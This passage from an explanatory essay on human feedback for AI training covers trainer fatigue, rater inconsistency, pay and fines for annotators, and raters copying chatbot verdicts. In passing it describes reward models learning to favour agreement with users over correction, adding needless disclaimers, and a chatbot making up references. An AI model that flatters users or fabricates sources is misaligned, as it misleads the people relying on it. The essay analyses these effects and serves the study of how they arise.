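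Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users grew bored with behaviour they had first enjoyed, and that satisfied users stopped responding, although a falling reward would normally mean that a program was getting worse. The total amount of feedback, including both rewards and punishments, also fell, so users weren't simply replacing praise with criticism.

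Feedback from two of the most active trainers supports the second explanation. User M responded to 594 actions and loved "roll calls", a game in which users join in if they agree with a statement. Cobot learned to choose roll calls for User M 99% of the time. User S responded to 69 actions and preferred comments on the social scene, which Cobot learned to choose 38% of the time, compared with 11% at random. Both users gave less feedback as Cobot learned what they liked. But User M may also have tired of typing commands, or of roll calls.

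Thomaz and colleagues expected a similar decline among the people teaching Sophie, the simulated kitchen robot, but found the opposite. The number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of the session. The average for the whole session was 0.77, and by the third quarter many teachers were sending about one message for every action. In interviews, people said they had realised their feedback was helping. Meanwhile, they sent fewer messages about particular objects, and those messages had no special effect. Tiredness would probably have reduced both kinds of message.

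The design of the Sophie study also made a decline less likely. People trained Sophie for only as long as they felt necessary, so a bored teacher could end the session instead of staying and no longer giving feedback. They also earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie baked. Cobot's users weren't paid, and their training had no end point. Effort might well rise while people discover that their feedback works, then fall once the learner has little left to learn.

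### Separating tiredness from satisfaction

During an ordinary training session, the trainer gets more tired while the agent gets more skilled, so either change could explain a drop in feedback. Researchers can separate the two causes by testing a fresh trainer with a trained agent and a tired trainer with an untrained one.

| Trainer and agent | Response rate if tiredness explains the fall | Response rate if satisfaction explains it |
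|---|---|---|
| Fresh trainer, untrained agent | 80% | 80% |
| Tired trainer, trained agent | 40% | 40% |
| Fresh trainer, trained agent | 80% | 40% |
| Tired trainer, untrained agent | 40% | 80% |

One study of TAMER, the program that learns to predict a teacher's feedback, came fairly close to this design. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues built a Tetris agent designed to play worse when its trainer gave less feedback. The agent measured recent feedback with a formula that gave most of the weight to the last few moves. If a trainer had responded to every move and then skipped one, the measure fell from 1 to 0.2, and the agent became more likely to choose a bad move.

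One group trained this agent, and a second group trained an agent that always played as well as it could. In a third group, the agent played badly on a schedule copied from someone in the first group, so trainers saw similar bad play that their own silence hadn't caused. Comparing the groups could show whether people respond to bad play itself or to its link with their silence.

Across all participants, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between groups. Among trainers whose agents had learned to play reasonably well, those whose agents responded to silence by deliberately playing badly gave more feedback than those whose agents always tried their best, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1, with 10 and 16 people). The researchers selected these trainers by how well their agents had learned, which the deliberate bad play could itself have affected. The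 experiment is weak evidence that mistakes can regain a trainer's attention.

In another experiment, Knox and colleagues told 27 people that they were teaching the Tetris agent and 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback, though some of the researchers had expected the teachers to give much less once the agent played reasonably well. A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by more than four to one, so rating recorded output may not reduce effort by itself. However, both groups were actually watching an agent learn from their feedback.

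The display can also change how hard people work. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues had 51 people train Tetris agents while seeing a graph of the agent's scores, a graph of its uncertainty, or no graph. Both graphs led people to train for longer and give more feedback, and the score graph also improved the agents' play. The uncertainty graph drew the most feedback, but agents trained with it played worse than those trained with no graph. The program's measure of uncertainty fell when the agent had received feedback in similar positions, whether or not the feedback was right. Trainers could therefore reduce the uncertainty shown with a careless key press, which may explain why more feedback didn't help.

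In a later study, *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed people six recordings of a robot arm making salad. In two it added an ingredient correctly, and in four it made a mistake, such as spilling onions or adding dishwasher pods. The researchers varied the order of the recordings systematically, so mistakes weren't concentrated at the start of the session the way they would be with a robot that was learning.

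Thirty-two people chose between rating the robot good or bad and telling it how to move. When the robot made a mistake, they gave instructions more often, marked a shorter part of the video and spent longer teaching. Another 30 people, who typed their feedback freely, wrote more about mistakes but did not spend significantly longer on them.

So people may give a better learner less detailed feedback even when they aren't tired. The study took about 15 minutes, which is too short to show how tiredness would add to this effect. People also didn't always give brief feedback out of laziness. They used the good-or-bad buttons more for the dishwasher pods than for the other mistakes, and one participant explained that the robot was missing a concept that no series of movements could teach.

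### The same hundred clips twice

Researchers can see how people's judgments change over time by holding the learner's behaviour fixed. Yu, Aronson and colleagues, in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, paid 90 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge a robot arm moving towards a button and pressing it. Half rated each three-second clip good or bad, and half gave it a score from 0 to 10. The second hundred of the 200 clips repeated the first hundred in the same order. The researchers didn't mention the repetition, and three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand hadn't noticed it.

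Every clip needed a rating before the next one would appear, so these workers resembled language model raters more than Sophie's teachers did.

| Type of feedback | How often people agreed with their first rating | Agreement from random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| Score from 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| Score from 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| Score from 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

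The last column assumes every button is equally likely. The task was about as simple as any in robot teaching, yet people changed nearly a quarter of their good-or-bad ratings within half an hour. They would change their ratings that often if each person had a usual opinion of each clip and a 14% chance of departing from it on each viewing.

Yu and colleagues argue that scores are about as consistent as good-or-bad ratings if differences of up to 2 points either way are allowed. That margin is generous on this scale, but scores can still be useful. They correlated about as well as good-or-bad ratings with the quantities that common robot-learning programs try to estimate. The researchers also built a filter that sorts scores into likely praise and likely criticism and estimates a confidence level for each. With the filter, a robot learned better from scores than from good-or-bad ratings.

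People's average ratings also changed. By the researchers' definition, 48 people became more generous in the second half, 26 became harsher and 16 stayed about the same. That definition is loose. It counted good-or-bad raters as changed if their share of "good" ratings moved by more than 5 percentage points, which would happen about three times in ten if someone switched 24 ratings at random. By a stricter statistical test, 15 of the 45 good-or-bad raters and 27 of the 45 scorers changed significantly.

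The robot's behaviour can't explain these changes, because the clips were identical. Tiredness might explain some of them, but so might practice or a changing standard, like the one that made dog trainers kinder to a dog that had just improved. Adding a group that took a long break before the second half would help separate these explanations. The study shows that a rater's answers can drift in half an hour, and that different raters can drift in opposite directions.

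### When raters can't stay silent

People who rate a chatbot's answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can stop giving feedback when they are satisfied, as Cobot's users may have done. Paid raters with a quota have to keep going, and when they are tired they may skim, guess or fall back on a habit such as choosing the first answer.

Suppose that fresh raters prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time, and that tiredness then turns 30% of the labels into coin flips. The better answer now wins

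0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

or 71% of the comparisons. If tired raters choose the first answer instead of flipping a coin, the better answer wins 86% of the time when it comes first and 56% when it comes second. With the order shuffled, these average out to 71%, so the damage is the same as from guessing.

If developers don't shuffle the order of answers, labelers' habit of choosing by position can make one of two equally good answers look better. If 30% of labels automatically go to the first answer and the rest split evenly, the first wins 65% of the time. A developer who always put the new model's answer first would wrongly conclude that the new model was better.

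Random guessing can look harmless because it favours neither answer. But it affects strong preferences much more than weak ones, as the scores from the Bradley–Terry model show:

| Fresh raters' preference | Gap in scores | Preference with 30% coin flips | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.28 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 71% | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 84% | 1.68 |

If 30% of labels are random, the worse answer will win half of those comparisons, or 15% of the total, however bad it is. The reward model therefore learns that a terrible answer is only moderately bad.

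This can matter when many weak preferences oppose a few strong ones, as in the earlier example where raters slightly preferred agreement with the user in nine pairs out of ten and strongly preferred correction in the tenth. If they choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time in the nine pairs and 5% of the time in the tenth, the average gap favours correction. If coin flips replace 30% of their choices, the average gap very slightly favours agreement, even though the coin flips favour neither answer in any pair.

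That example assumes that tired raters guess equally often on every pair. They would probably still notice many glaring mistakes, so the labels would stay more reliable where one answer is clearly better. If they missed mainly subtle errors, the labels would shift towards answers that look good at a glance, and shuffling the order wouldn't help.

### Errors that raters share

If raters guess independently, a developer can make up for much of the lost precision by collecting more labels. This works less well when their errors are correlated, for instance because everyone on a shift is working to the same deadline. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would be equally informative:

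n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of labels and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If each label has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the correlations. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average, and the formula gives the number of independent labels whose average would have the same variance.

With 100 labels and a correlation ρ of only 0.05, the effective sample size is 100 / 5.95, or about 17. If the better answer gets 71% of the labels, the standard error is 11 percentage points instead of the 4.5 it would be if the labels were independent. Collecting 1,000 labels raises the effective sample size only to about 20, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also 20.

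Spreading the work across more raters can help if the correlation is between labels from the same person. Suppose ten raters give ten labels each, and only labels from the same rater are correlated, at 0.05. The 100 labels then carry about as much information as 69 independent ones. If all ten raters work under the same conditions and tire in the same way, labels from different raters will still be somewhat correlated.

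Correlation between raters' errors makes the average of their judgments less precise but doesn't necessarily bias it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out a separate problem when working conditions regularly push judgments the same way. The average then settles on the wrong value, even if raters' errors are otherwise independent.

### Inconsistent scores in two public datasets

People who rate language model outputs can be inconsistent too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for pairs of similar items scored by the same person. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, and found that 19.9% of the PRISM pairs and 35.7% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

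These figures are rough because software chose the pairs by comparing the meaning of the prompts, and similar prompts can deserve different scores. The PluriHarms figure also comes from only seven pairs, each rated by many people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of them, one prompt was more harmful than the other. The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test, and on those, scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time and by 16 to 30 points another 12.5%. One person scored a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

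The PRISM figures don't fit together well. If about 80% of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by at least 58 points on average to produce the reported average difference of 23.7. The paper also gives the typical person's rate of inconsistency as 56.4%. The figures may not all describe the same set of pairs, in which case 19.9% could be too low.

Some people in PRISM also scored an identical answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 of these cases, in which the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real opinion to report. They classed another 14 as "constructed preferences", meaning opinions formed on the spot, such as whether a neutral answer about Kanye West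 was balanced or evasive.

All 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so they can't show how often people contradict themselves on identical items, or what anyone was thinking. The researchers relied largely on content to tell the two main classes apart, assigning greetings to the first and controversial topics to the second. Their finding that content strongly predicts the class therefore follows partly from the definitions. Someone who has scored dozens of answers might also give "Hello" a 10 out of boredom, or because the previous answer was much better.

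In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This is a large effect for a routine cleaning step, and the step would make a model trained on those verdicts more cautious.

It is unclear whether the new verdicts are better. Someone who gives nearly everything a score between 90 and 100 can't be very inconsistent, so the limits of the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and high scores. A tired rater who gives every prompt a 95 would also pass the filter. Removing the same number of raters at random would show how many verdicts change just because there are fewer raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model.

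The cause of the inconsistency is also unknown. Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that people weren't paying attention by noting that raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. That counts against the idea that a few careless people caused the problem, but a person can pass an obvious check and still skim later prompts. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences between raters. This would fit a temporary cause such as tiredness, but also prompts that are hard to score consistently.

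### Stress as a possible cause

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful working conditions change what raters prefer as well as how careful they are. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model, the scores depend on the rater's state. Suppose raters choose a measured answer over an emotionally intense one 70% of the time when calm and 40% of the time when strained. If a third of the labels come from strained raters, the measured answer wins 60% of the comparisons, and a reward model trained on those labels learns a preference that matches neither state.

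The change might come from the material, if raters spend hours reading distressing conversations. It might also carry over from other work, since the same people may label harmful content for one project and compare answers for another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, with less on people who compare answers.

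They set out five predictions, with thresholds for how large an effect would count, and a plan for a pilot study. The pilot would measure features of publicly available models' answers, including an intense, validating emotional style that they suspect strained raters reward. It could find the style but couldn't trace it to strained raters, because a model can also learn it from the text it was first trained on, from example answers or from raters who simply like it. The authors don't claim to infer how any particular model was trained. Testing whether strained raters cause the style requires records of raters' hours, breaks and previous tasks, which public datasets usually lack.

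### Checking for tiredness

Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports a direct measurement of label quality against time worked. Quality fell by 0.08 per hour for people making simple choices between two answers and by 0.06 per hour for people using a five-point scale. But each group had only five people, and the paper doesn't define its measure of quality. If 0.08 means 8 percentage points of accuracy, a rater who started at 90% would be below chance after six hours, so the decline couldn't continue at that rate. The figures are too uncertain to use for planning shifts.

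A developer could measure the decline better by giving raters the same pairs of answers early and late in a shift. As with the repeated robot clips, the pairs would stay the same while the raters became more tired. The developer should choose at random which pairs to repeat and when, and leave enough time between showings that raters don't remember them.

The repeats should also swap the order of the two answers, to distinguish guessing from a habit of choosing the answer in the same position. In the earlier example, the better answer wins 80% of the time with fresh raters, and 30% of labels then become careless. If each viewing is independent, the results would be as follows.

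| What happens to 30% of labels | Same answer chosen both times | First position both times | Second position both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 59% | 21% | 21% |
| Always the first answer | 54% | 38% | 8% |

Guessing produces equal numbers in the last two columns, while a habit of choosing the first answer produces a large imbalance. Fresh raters would choose the same answer 68% of the time. To detect a fall from 68% to 59% reliably, a developer would need roughly 430 repeated pairs from fresh raters and another 430 from tired ones. That is little extra work for a project that collects tens of thousands of comparisons, although it would need more pairs if only a few raters supplied all the repeats.

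Timestamps take even less effort to collect, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include them. Two answers of 300 words each take about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a judgment in ten seconds is suspicious. But raters also speed up with practice. If their times fall while their answers to repeated pairs stay consistent, they are probably getting better at the job. If their consistency falls too, they are probably rushing.

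These checks would not detect a tired rater who starts following a consistent rule, such as always preferring the longer answer. That rater would work fast, agree with their own earlier late-shift labels and show no habit of choosing by position. A developer can look for such rules by comparing fresh and tired raters' choices on the same pairs and checking for a shift towards longer answers, confident wording or other surface features. Raters can also tire because the criterion is hard to learn and apply, in which case a shorter shift may not be enough.

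## Labels given offline and for pay

Sophie's teachers saw the robot's next action within seconds of sending a message, and they earned more if it baked well. Most people who rate language model responses never see the model learn, and they usually earn the same however well it performs. They therefore lack some of the information that helps teachers adjust their teaching, and much of the incentive to be careful.

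### What a teacher learns by watching

A teacher who watches the learner can tell whether a signal had the intended effect. Sophie's teachers tried attaching messages to particular objects, saw that nothing changed and stopped.

A rater working offline doesn't see how the model changes in response to the labels. Suppose one answer corrects a user's mistake and ends with a long disclaimer, while the other repeats the mistake and has no disclaimer. The rater picks the first because of the correction, but the reward model receives only the choice, not the reason for it. If corrections and disclaimers usually appear together in the data, the fitting procedure can't separate them, and the trained model may start adding disclaimers to everything. A live teacher would see this happening and begin to reject the disclaimers, but the offline rater goes on giving the same labels.

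If this rater judges 60 pairs a day and the developer retrains the model once a week, the rater gives 300 labels before the problem could show. In a batch of 50,000 comparisons, those 300 labels are 0.6% of the data. Even a rater who tried the new model couldn't tell how their own labels had affected it.

Wrong beliefs about the learner last longer too. Someone who thinks a robot can't lift a bowl learns otherwise when it lifts one. A rater who thinks a chatbot looks up its references may treat a wrong page number as a copying error, even though the model made up the whole reference. Developers can correct some of these beliefs by showing raters the current model, as Dandekar and colleagues recommend.

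Raters also lack the encouragement that Sophie's teachers got from seeing their feedback work. This loss may be small, since Knox and colleagues' Tetris trainers gave about as much feedback when they wrongly believed they were critiquing a recording.

Offline labels also have advantages. One small reward was enough to throw off MacGlashan's TurtleBot, whereas one odd label among thousands barely affects a reward model. The developer can also shuffle the answers, compare raters and throw out bad data before it reaches the language model.

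### Between a live lesson and a single batch

Some ways of collecting labels bring back part of what the rater loses.

| Setting | What the person sees after giving feedback | When the learner changes |
|---|---|---|
| Live robot teaching | The learner's next action | Within seconds |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in a chatbot | The next reply, from an unchanged model | At a later update, if at all |
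| Repeated rounds of comparisons | In later rounds, answers from a newer model | Between rounds |
| One batch of comparisons | The next pair | After the rater has finished |

When developers collect labels in repeated rounds, raters who notice answers getting longer every week can start choosing shorter ones. This works only if the same people stay on the project. It also conflicts with hiding which model wrote each answer, a safeguard against shifting standards. A developer could instead tell raters separately how their labels changed the model, for example that last month's labels made it apologise more, and ask whether they had wanted that.

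Chatbot users may wrongly believe that their ratings immediately change the chatbot's replies. For example, a user might give a long answer a thumbs-down and type "shorter, please". The next answer is shorter because of the typed request, but the user may think the thumbs-down caused the change. That user could then start using the button to request changes for the current conversation, and a developer who later trains on the votes would treat them as judgments of quality.

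### Choosing differently because an AI will learn

Raters who can't see the learner may still try to teach it. The best evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people played as responders. Some knew that their choices would train an AI to make offers, and they changed those choices to teach it to offer fairly, whether or not they could benefit themselves. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU.

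*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), a shorter paper, describes two experiments with this design in detail. The two papers may share experiments, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The 110 people in the training group saw a webcam icon and a reminder that the AI was learning from their choices, and they expected to play against that AI in a later session. They rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the 103 people in the control group did (p = 0.01), but no more of the fair ones.

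People who expected to face the AI themselves may have rejected unfair offers to get better ones later. The second experiment therefore added a group of 107 people who learned that only other participants would face the AI. This group also rejected unfair offers more often than the control group (p < 0.001), and didn't differ detectably from the 127 people who expected to face the AI themselves (p = 0.69).

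Teaching these lessons cost participants very little. Treiman and colleagues paid a bonus of 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost a participant 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. The researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently with more money at stake.

Being watched could also make people act more fairly. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the researchers tested this by removing the webcam icon, and people training the AI still gave up money to make it fairer. When participants returned two or three days later, the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often. Raters might likewise carry habits from one project to the next.

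These participants never saw the AI learn while they were choosing, so people can want to teach an AI even when they can't watch it learn. An AI trained on their choices would overestimate how often people normally reject low offers. Treiman gives the example of people driving extra carefully because a self-driving car is learning from them. In a city where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that learned only from their best behaviour might be less safe.

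A rater might similarly choose a more formal or cautious answer than they would want for themselves. Thinking like a teacher could also help by making a rater choose a correction over flattery. However, most choices between two chatbot answers lack the obvious standard of fairness that the ultimatum game has.

The motive is also uncertain. Kool, one of the researchers, told WashU that they hadn't asked participants about their reasons, and that people may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) investigated this in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, using three experiments in which people trained an AI that would respond to proposals instead of making them. People still rejected unfair offers, even though someone who expected to make those proposals would have earned more, both immediately and later, by accepting low offers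 and teaching the AI to do the same.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. Their result is evidence that people weren't carefully planning for personal gain, but a person could also decide, after plenty of thought, that an AI shouldn't accept unfair offers.

### Who reads the notice

Privacy rules increasingly require companies to tell users about AI training and ask for their consent. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, tested whether disclosure and consent change the data. In the first of two experiments, they varied whether people could opt in to AI training and whether they could read how their choices would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, but most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while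 those who read the information rejected more unfair offers.

In the second experiment, detailed and brief notices led to similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that informing people changes the data only if they engage with the information. That may be right, but people chose whether to read, and those who care most about fairness may be more likely both to read a notice and to reject unfair offers. Assigning people at random to read the notice would separate the two explanations.

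This matters more for votes collected inside a chatbot, because paid raters generally know that they are working on an AI system. Suppose 50% of users who haven't read the notice would give a blunt but accurate answer a thumbs-up, compared with 70% of those who have. If 10% of users have read the notice, the answer gets a thumbs-up 52% of the time. If a redesigned page raises the share who have read it to 40%, the figure rises to 58%, although the answer is the same. A developer can check for this by recording which users opened the notice.

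### Pay for a good cake and pay for a label

Sophie's teachers could earn up to $5 by training the robot well. The same scheme would give a rater little reason to take care. Suppose 100 raters give 500 labels each, and the developer offers every rater up to $5 extra, depending on the average care taken over all 50,000 labels. A rater who guessed throughout would lower their own bonus by 5 cents. If guessing saved three minutes per label, it would save them 25 hours of work.

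*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that developers can learn little about any one rater's effort from the finished model's performance. That performance is known only after training, depends on many people's labels and is hard to summarise in one number. Developers therefore have to rely on selecting raters, instructing them and checking their labels.

Published accounts of how they did this differ a good deal. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto, quotes several of them. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They compared applicants' choices with their own and applied a "soft" cut-off at 75% agreement. They also scored applicants' answers to sensitive prompts and asked how well they could recognise sensitive speech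 about different groups.

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They chose people whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, and didn't filter them by agreement, though they banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped a larger, more varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked one. That same year, DeepMind's raters judged whether an answer broke specific rules, such as a ban on giving financial advice.

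These accounts are four years old, and companies may work differently now. Pay figures are harder to interpret. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a cost of two to five dollars per comparison, which would come to $30–75 an hour at four minutes each. That is what the developer pays, and the rater may get much less.

### What it takes to deter guessing

Suppose a label pays $1, careful work takes four minutes, guessing takes one, and the rater's time is worth $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute. After subtracting the value of that time, the rater earns 20 cents from a careful label and 80 cents from a guess.

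The developer now checks 10% of the labels against an expert's choices and fines the rater for each mismatch. To make careful work pay better, the fine has to satisfy

fine > 0.60 / (share of labels checked × (failure rate of guesses − failure rate of careful work))

If guesses fail half the checks and careful work never fails, the fine must exceed 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.50), or $12. But careful raters also disagree with experts. If that makes them fail a quarter of the checks, the fine must exceed 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.25), or $24.

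| Fine | How often careful work fails a check | Careful label earns, on average | Guess earns, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| $12 | Never | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| $12 | A quarter of the time | −$0.10 | $0.20 |
| $24 | A quarter of the time | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |

With the larger fine in the last row, guessing no longer pays better than careful work, but careful raters would also be better off spending their time elsewhere. The developer would have to raise the pay to $1.40 per label for careful raters to break even.

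A check that careful raters usually pass would be a better remedy than checking more labels. If the developer checked every label, the fine could fall to $2.40, but careful raters would pay it ten times as often and still lose an average of 60 cents per label, though their pay would depend less on luck.

These thresholds assume that each rater has a fixed number of labels to do. If work is unlimited, a rater who guesses can also use the saved time to guess at more labels. The fine would then have to exceed $15 instead of $12, even if careful work never failed a check.

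A bonus for passing a check gives the same incentive as an equal fine for failing one, and it's easier to imagine a company using a bonus. But bonuses can be expensive. With a $24 bonus, careful raters would earn an average of $1.80 per label in bonuses, although the developer could offset this by lowering or removing the basic payment.

### Checking raters against themselves

Liu and colleagues propose checking whether raters agree with their own earlier choices rather than an expert's. They assume a rater either judges a pair carefully or picks an answer at random. Preferences have no single correct answer, so a careful rater with unusual tastes can fail an expert's check but should still choose fairly consistently when a pair comes up again.

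Suppose a careful rater agrees with the expert 75% of the time and with their own earlier choice 90% of the time, while a guesser agrees with either 50% of the time. Telling the two raters apart, with about a 5% chance of error either way, would take roughly 40 expert checks but only about 13 repeated pairs. If the developer in the pay example used repeated pairs, careful raters would fail only 10% of checks. The fine would have to exceed $15, and careful raters would lose 15 cents per label to fines on average, instead of 60.

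A consistency check won't catch a labeler who always picks the longer answer, so a developer also needs experts to check some of the labels, preferably on pairs where one answer is clearly wrong.

Liu and colleagues then ask how to turn the results of such checks into pay. They compare a binary contract, which has only two levels of pay, with a linear contract, under which pay rises steadily with the measured quality of the rater's work. Their benchmark is an ideal in which the company can observe quality directly. The company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to

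1 / √(I × n × log n) with a binary contract

1 / (I × n) with a linear contract

where n is the number of checks and I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one check reveals about the rater's quality. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its earlier size with a binary contract and to 25% with a linear one. Liu and colleagues prove that no other kind of contract can shrink it at a faster rate than the linear one.

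Earlier work by Frick and colleagues had favoured binary contracts. Workers in their model could choose only between separate levels of effort, whereas Liu's raters can choose any level in between. Liu's assumption seems more realistic for people who can read an answer more or less carefully. But these formulas describe only how fast the shortfall shrinks as checks accumulate, so a company would still have to work out how large the shortfall is for its own raters.

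### Labels that another model writes

Both kinds of check are designed to catch careless raters who guess. But a rater can instead paste the two answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. If this takes one minute, it is as quick as guessing, and the rater is far more likely to pass the checks.

If the copied verdicts match the expert's 85% of the time, the low end of the range the *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives for AI judges, they fail 15% of checks, compared with 25% for careful work in the example. With a $24 fine and the original $1 per label, a rater earns 44 cents by copying and loses 40 cents by working carefully. Raising the fine increases copying's advantage. Repeated pairs may not help either, because a chatbot will often give the same verdict twice.

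There seems to be no estimate of how many raters do this when comparing answers. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of crowdworkers on a summarising task had used a language model, but chatbots have changed a great deal since then, and choosing between two answers is different from writing a summary.

*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), a trial registered by researchers at Clemson University, may show how penalties affect the temptation to rely on AI. The trial, which was still running in September 2026, has people count objects in pictures, with and without an AI's suggested answer, and tests how fines for errors affect their reliance on the suggestion. Counting has right answers, so fines may make people check the suggestion. A rater judging a matter of taste has no independent way to check a chatbot's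 choice, and may follow it more closely for fear of a fine.

Labels that raters copy from a chatbot may be accurate. But a developer who buys human labels to check an AI judge would then be comparing one AI with another, at roughly ten times the price. If 30 of 100 raters used the same chatbot, each of its mistakes would appear 30 times and look like agreement between people.

The clearest signs that a rater is copying a chatbot's verdicts might come from pairs that people disagree about, since Zhang and colleagues' AI judge picked winners on those pairs as readily as on others. A rater who agreed with one popular chatbot on nearly all of them would be worth checking, though some people may make the same choices on their own. Time spent on a pair is a weaker sign, because a rater can copy the verdict and then leave the page open for four minutes.

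### Whose standard the rater should apply

A check also needs a standard, and developers often haven't decided whose to use. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. Under *extension*, raters apply the developer's own standard to cases the developer has no time to judge. Under *evidence*, they supply information the developer lacks, either about a fact or what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they decide how the system should behave on behalf of the wider public, and the developer has a reason to follow their decision even if it disagrees with them.

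The best role depends on the question. The examples below follow Coyne's recommendations, and the last column applies his views on selecting and checking raters.

| Question for the rater | Role | What the developer should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers' tastes | Agreement with the developer's own choices |
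| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Expertise, and agreement among qualified raters |
| Is it offensive to repeat certain words from popular songs? | Evidence about a community's views | Whether the raters reflect the community |
| Should the chatbot take a position on a political controversy? | Authority | Whether the raters are a random, representative group |

OpenAI's description of InstructGPT clearly fits extension. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they chose raters who agreed with them. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 project under evidence, because it relied on the crowdworkers' own understanding of helpfulness and harm. That classification is less certain, because Anthropic's stated aim was to test its training methods, and it may have left those terms open more for convenience than because of a view about the raters' role.

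Ordinary paid raters have a much weaker claim to authority. Coyne argues that they could have it only as a representative group, and only if the developer agreed to let their decisions count. A company that removes raters for disagreeing with it can't present the remaining labels as the public's decision. Coyne warns that such a claim could make the company seem less responsible for harm caused by its model, even though it still controls the standard.

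Fines make the choice of role more important. In the earlier example about length, 40% of raters like long answers and choose them 90% of the time. If the developer checks their labels against the majority's preference for short answers, honest members of this group fail 90% of the checks, while those who guess at random fail half. With a $24 fine and 10% of labels checked, honesty costs them an average of $2.16 per label, guessing costs $1.20, and always choosing the short answer costs nothing. They would therefore save money by hiding their preference, and the developer might mistake the rise in agreement for better work.

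Under extension, this result is sensible if the developer wants short answers, although clear instructions would achieve it more cheaply. When raters are supposed to show what the public wants, the same result removes the information the developer was paying for. Self-consistency checks are better for learning what the public wants, because people with minority tastes can still pass them.

Vague instructions leave raters to choose their own role. OpenAI asked its raters to ensure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could think this meant applying company policy, their own judgment or the community's standards. He suggests this confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree. It probably can't explain all the disagreement, since raters with the same role in mind can still want answers of different lengths.

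Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities, with suitable raters, instructions and checks for each. This would cost more, and the developer would still have to decide how much each quality counts when an answer is polite but wrong. He acknowledges this problem and notes that a single overall label doesn't avoid it, because each rater then weighs the qualities implicitly.

The choice of role also determines whether the change in behaviour that Treiman and colleagues found is a fault. Choices that people alter to improve the AI are misleading if the developer wants to know what people accept in everyday life, but closer to what it asked for if it wants people to decide how the AI should behave. The same rater may therefore give different labels when asked "Which answer do you prefer?" and "Which answer should the assistant give?" Developers could measure the difference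 by randomly assigning raters one of the two questions about the same pairs.

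## Answers that raters cannot easily check

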